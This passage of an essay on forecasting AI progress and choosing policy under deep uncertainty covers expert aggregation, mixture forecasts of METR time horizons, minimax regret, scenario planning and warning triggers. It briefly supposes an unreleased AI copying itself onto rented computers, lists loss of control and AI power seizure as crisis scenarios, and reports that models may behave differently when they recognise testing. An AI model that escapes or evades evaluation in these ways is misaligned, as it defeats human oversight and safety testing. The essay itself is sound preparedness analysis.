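independent experts. With r = 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. Asking ninety more people from the same circle therefore adds almost nothing, while one person who uses different evidence can add a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

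Experts may also be answering different questions. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. An engineer who expects AGI in 2032 and an economist who expects ordinary growth in 2035 may not disagree, if the engineer also expects firms to adopt AGI slowly. Some disagreement remains even after people settle the definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

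An expert's good track record should count most on the kind of question where they earned it. If someone has predicted benchmark scores well, their forecast of next year's scores deserves extra weight, but their forecast of employment in 2035 deserves hardly any. Expertise in AI is no substitute for a track record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'.

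"I do not know" is a different answer from "it will not happen", although people often treat them alike. Suppose four experts say how likely AI is to gain a dangerous ability within five years. Three answer 60%, 40% and 2%, and the fourth says she doesn't know. Counting her answer as zero gives an average of 26%, while leaving her out gives 34%. It would be better to ask her whether she would rather win $100 if the ability arrives in that time or if a die lands on six. If she prefers the die, she thinks the chance is below about 17%, which is more informative than her first answer.

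On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander demands that people who doubt the trend explain why. This demand applies only to people who make a definite claim, including those who are confident that AI will reach some alarming level by a certain date. People who are unsure don't have to explain themselves.

### A forecast that combines rival trends

None of the three experts believes the average of their numbers, 34%. A mixture forecast keeps their rival views separate. The forecaster gives each view a weight, works out what would happen if that view were right, and adds up the weighted results.

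Suppose that in January 2026 she wants to know whether an AI system will have a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, by the end of 2027. She starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes. She considers four scenarios: growth at each of the two recent doubling times that METR calculated, growth with a doubling time of 207 days (slightly slower than METR's average since 2019), and a plateau. She uses her own judgment to weight them.

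| Assumption | Weight | Date for 167 hours | Adds to the chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 30% | February 2027 | 30% |
| Doubling every 131 days | 30% | September 2027 | 30% |
| Doubling every 207 days | 20% | September 2028 | 0 |
| Plateau | 20% | Never | 0 |

Her 60% forecast is cruder than it looks because she counts each trend as an exact prediction. If the 131-day trend slipped by four months, her forecast would fall to 30%.

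In May, METR reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. She takes 16 hours as the reading. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each assumption's weight by the likelihood of that reading under that assumption, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

For the likelihoods she needs the size of the measurement error. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.7 doublings. If an assumption misses the reading by g doublings, its relative likelihood is

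e^(−g² / (2 × 0.7²))

METR evaluated the model in March, about 120 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, so she calculates what each assumption predicts for that date. For now, she takes the plateau to mean that time horizons stay at 320 minutes.

| Assumption | Predicted time horizon | Gap, in doublings | Relative likelihood | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13.6 hours | 0.24 | 0.94 | 30% | 51% |
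| 131 days | 10.1 hours | 0.67 | 0.63 | 30% | 34% |
| 207 days | 8.0 hours | 1.01 | 0.36 | 20% | 13% |
| Plateau | 5.3 hours | 1.58 | 0.08 | 20% | 3% |

The two faster trends now have 85% of the weight between them, so her forecast rises from 60% to 85%.

Much of that rise comes from choosing a plateau that was easy to refute. Hardly anyone who expects a plateau thinks it began in November 2025. If she replaces that plateau with a logistic curve that starts at the 131-day pace and levels off at 64 hours, her forecast rises only to 72%. The curve predicts 9.4 hours for March, almost as much as the matching exponential, so it keeps 17% of the weight.

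The error may also be larger than 0.7 doublings. Every prediction starts from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is uncertain, and individual systems can be above or below the trend. The next table doubles the error and varies the plateau's starting weight, keeping the other three weights in the same proportions to each other.

| Plateau's starting weight | Forecast before the reading | Error 0.7, plateau at 5.3 hours | Error 0.7, ceiling of 64 hours | Error 1.4, plateau at 5.3 hours | Error 1.4, ceiling of 64 hours |
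|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| 20% | 60% | 85% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| 40% | 45% | 81% | 57% | 56% | 48% |

Her forecast ranges from 48% to 86%, depending on choices on which reasonable people could differ. The reading always raises the forecast, but sometimes by as little as three percentage points. With the smaller error, the reading nearly rules out the view that progress had already stopped. It provides little evidence about whether progress will stop at 64 hours.

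### From a test score to a social effect

All these percentages are about a test score, and the test may not exist by 2027. METR's longest tasks in early 2026 took people about 30 hours, which is too short to confirm a time horizon of 167 hours. The forecaster has to say in advance which test would count and what happens to her forecast if nobody builds one.

To forecast a social effect, she needs another step. Suppose she wants the chance that at least 10% fewer people will work as software developers in the United States at the end of 2029 than at the end of 2026. If P is the chance of a 167-hour system by the end of 2027, the answer is

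P × (chance of the job losses if it arrives) + (1 − P) × (chance if it does not)

She asks two advisers, and both accept her figure of 72% for P. One expects bottlenecks to slow adoption and puts the chance of the job losses at 5% if the system arrives and 2% if it doesn't. The other expects agents to remove the bottlenecks and puts the chances at 60% and 20%.

| Chance of a 167-hour system | Adviser who expects bottlenecks | Adviser who expects fast adoption |
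|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3% | 39% |
| 72% | 4% | 49% |
| 86% | 5% | 54% |
| 100% | 5% | 60% |

Her highest estimate of the job losses is about 16 times her lowest, whereas her highest estimate of the test score was less than twice her lowest. The last row shows that if she knew for certain that the system was coming, the advisers' estimates would be even further apart, because they disagree about employers, not about AI. To narrow their disagreement, she would have to study how firms that already have good coding agents change their hiring.

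### Habits of a good forecaster

It helps to start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, before considering what is special about the present one. Otherwise forecasters tend to base their number on the most vivid story. Each link in the forecast needs its own class. For the trend, that might be the record of other technologies or, when less information is available, Lindy's law. For adoption, it might be how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors, or how quickly firms took up earlier office software. If two sensible classes give very different answers, the difference is a rough measure of the forecaster's uncertainty.

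The forecaster can then adjust her forecast for causes, such as a shortage of chips or a new training method. She should write down the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Causal stories are easy to invent, and without a written record she won't be able to tell later which ones improved the forecast.

She should forecast the links separately, as with the two advisers, so that she can see which one drives the answer.

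Before new results arrive, she should write down which ones would change her mind, so that she will find it harder to explain them away. At the start of July 2027, her 89-day trend predicts about 500 hours, the 131-day trend about 115 and the 207-day trend about 38. A reliable reading below 40 hours would therefore count heavily against both faster trends.

Finally, she should score the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, she can use a simple form of the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is her probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes 60% and says so, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

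The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of skill, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. A forecaster needs dozens of scored forecasts, with deadlines soon enough that she can still use what she learns. Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

Officials often ignore forecasts because hearing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell them whether anything they do would change that chance. It is more useful to forecast the event twice, once assuming the government adopts a policy and once assuming it doesn't.

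### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people cannot agree even on rough probabilities. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defines deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be. The phrase comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had used it about climate policy.

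The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. If people can't agree on the forecast, they never get to choose a policy. RAND's alternative, robust decision making, starts from the policies. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in very many possible futures and look for the ones in which it fails. They then change the policy and test it again. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

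The RAND team tried this on economic growth and the environment over a century. The policy that held up best set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted its measures every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. It did well under four views of what makes a future desirable. The researchers then asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against them.

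A small example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for dangerous AI by hiring specialists, securing computer networks and passing emergency laws. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including the damage from AI, in billions of dollars, if progress is fast or slow.

| Policy | Fast progress | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
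| Act early | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected loss is 10 + 20p from acting early and 100p from waiting. Acting early has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 12.5%. A minister who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 80% can both support acting early without resolving their disagreement.

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which doesn't require the probability p. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. Waiting has a regret of 70 if progress is fast, and acting early has a regret of 10 if progress is slow. Each has zero regret in the other future, so the choice is to act early.

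The two methods give different answers when p is low. At p = 10%, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 12 from acting early, but minimax regret still favours acting early. Someone with good evidence for the 10% should use that estimate. The regret rule is for people who have no such evidence or can't agree on it.

Suppose the government can also act in stages. It trains the specialists and drafts the laws now, but delays the expensive measures until there are signs of fast progress.

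| Policy | Fast progress | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Act in stages | 38 | 3 | 8 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Acting in stages has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule favors it, even though it is never the lowest-cost policy once the future is known. It also has the lowest average cost when the chance of fast progress is between about 5% and 47%. Maximin, a more cautious rule based only on each policy's worst outcome, favors acting early, because 30 is less than 38. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, also describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two rules.

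Analysts can use probabilities where they trust them and minimize regret where they don't. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers built 100 versions of economists' climate policy models and averaged over the uncertain numbers within each version. They then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across versions, rather than averaging across them, because nobody knows which structure is right. This favoured faster cuts in emissions. Someone forecasting AI could do the same by averaging over doubling times while treating exponential growth and a plateau as separate models.

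Minimax regret works only for futures that somebody has listed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns". The choice of futures can also determine which policy the rule picks. Suppose someone adds a future in which early rules prevent defenders from using AI, so that acting early leads to a loss of 120 and waiting to a loss of 20. If those are the only two policies, the largest regret of acting early is now 100, and the rule switches to waiting. An unlikely future can have this effect as easily as a likely one, so people who use the rule still have to argue about probability when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

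### Scenarios and warning signs

Governments often rank risks by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. Britain correctly expected a pandemic and ranked pandemic influenza first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but it did not prepare for a disease that people spread before they have symptoms, such as COVID-19.

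One suggestion is to work through many scenarios and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased AI system copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would notice, who would be in charge, and would anyone have the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off? Officials can answer these questions today without knowing how likely the event is.

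Which scenarios planners choose can still bias the plan. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism, and much of the resulting list of needs did too. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and writing a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They do this for four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to seize power.

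In the team's pilot, coordinating government institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The order changed when the team counted only how often a measure would decide the outcome. Coordinating government institutions would do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. If the first result holds up, governments could start on coordination before they agree on how much risk to accept. The evidence is thin, though, because the team rated only 13 of 65 possible government responses, mostly by its own judgment, and it considers the ranking tentative.

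Acting in stages depends on noticing the signs in time. An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people agree to watch, ideally deciding in advance how to respond. AI companies have adopted some "if-then commitments", which call for stronger safeguards if a test gives a dangerous result.

The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way at a time horizon of 160 hours, and new safeguards take a year to build. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at 20 hours. If it doubles every 207 days, the trigger can be set at 47 hours. Both figures are above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably this spring, so a government that wanted such a trigger would first have to pay for a better test.

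False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a danger is present in one year out of ten, and an indicator detects it 90% of the time but goes off in 10% of safe years. In a hundred years it would give nine true alarms and nine false ones. If a government banned a product at every alarm, half of its bans would be mistaken. It would do better to respond first with a small, reversible step, such as extra testing or a short delay, and save drastic measures for when tests confirm the danger.

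Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers work at all. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but people argued about what each milestone meant, and none of them changed policy dramatically. Mengesha and colleagues see the same problem with thresholds but want commitments anyway, because once a threshold is crossed it is too late to decide who has the authority to act. A workable compromise is to agree in advance who must meet, what powers they have and how soon they must publish a decision, but to leave the decision itself open.

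The right sign to act on also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but governments need to prepare the programs that provide it earlier, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

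Measures that a government can undo are valuable for the same reason as acting in stages. A reporting rule that expires after two years commits the government to much less than a permanent licensing system with its own agency. But waiting can also have consequences that can't be undone, for example if a company releases a model for download in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of timing such measures the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

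A measure chosen early can become less useful as AI methods change. Some governments decide which models need extra safeguards by how much computation was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and the rules do not count that computation.

Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. They also find it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

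The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two arrangements that may ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of risk triggers specific safeguards, and in the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. They differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because a company can then release it under the first but not the second. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma when it discusses what a single American state should do.

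Governments can also try to produce the missing evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The payoff table gives a sense of what such evidence could be worth. If the chance of fast progress is 20%, the cheapest policy is to act in stages, which costs $10 billion on average. A government that knew in advance whether progress would be fast or slow would spend $30 billion if fast and nothing if slow, an average of $6 billion. A government that doesn't know should therefore be willing to pay up to $4 billion for perfect information, provided that the information arrives before it has to choose.

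### Two objections

Critics of precaution say its drawbacks are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues list several. Rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, make it harder to share models openly, and keep defenders from using AI against attackers. Some researchers will never start projects that would have succeeded, and nobody can count those projects. If every possible catastrophe justifies another safety measure, there is no point at which to stop adding them.

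This is a good reason to put the costs in the table. Let C be the cost of acting early when progress is slow, which was 10 in the example. Acting early has a lower average cost than waiting only if the chance of fast progress is above C / (70 + C), which is 12.5% when C is 10 and 42% when C is 50. If C exceeds 70, even minimax regret favours waiting. The critics are right that some precautions fail this test, and they can show that a particular measure fails by estimating its C. Their objection is much weaker against cheap measures, such as training people to evaluate AI, which would be useful at any pace of progress.

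Another complaint is that people use uncertainty to justify whatever policy they already wanted. Some argue that governments should stop AI because nobody knows what it will do, while others argue for leaving it alone for the same reason. Uncertainty alone supports neither policy, just as insiders' ignorance alone is not evidence that AI's effects will be large or small.

Uncertainty can still count against particular policies once people state how large a loss each would bring in each future. In the example, waiting has the lowest expected loss of the three policies only if the chance of fast progress is below about 5%, so anyone who recommends waiting has to defend that number. Anyone who wants to act fully at the start rather than in stages has to defend a chance above 47%. It is also fair to ask advocates to describe a future in which their policy would be a mistake, and what early signs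 of it they would expect. If they can't, they aren't basing their recommendation on uncertainty.

The same question is awkward for people who recommend building up institutions, because that takes time. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they propose would not be ready if the shortest forecasts are right. A training programme that produces its first experts in 2031 would not help in a 2028 crisis. A government that takes the short forecasts seriously should therefore begin with what it can finish in months, such as deciding which agency is in charge.
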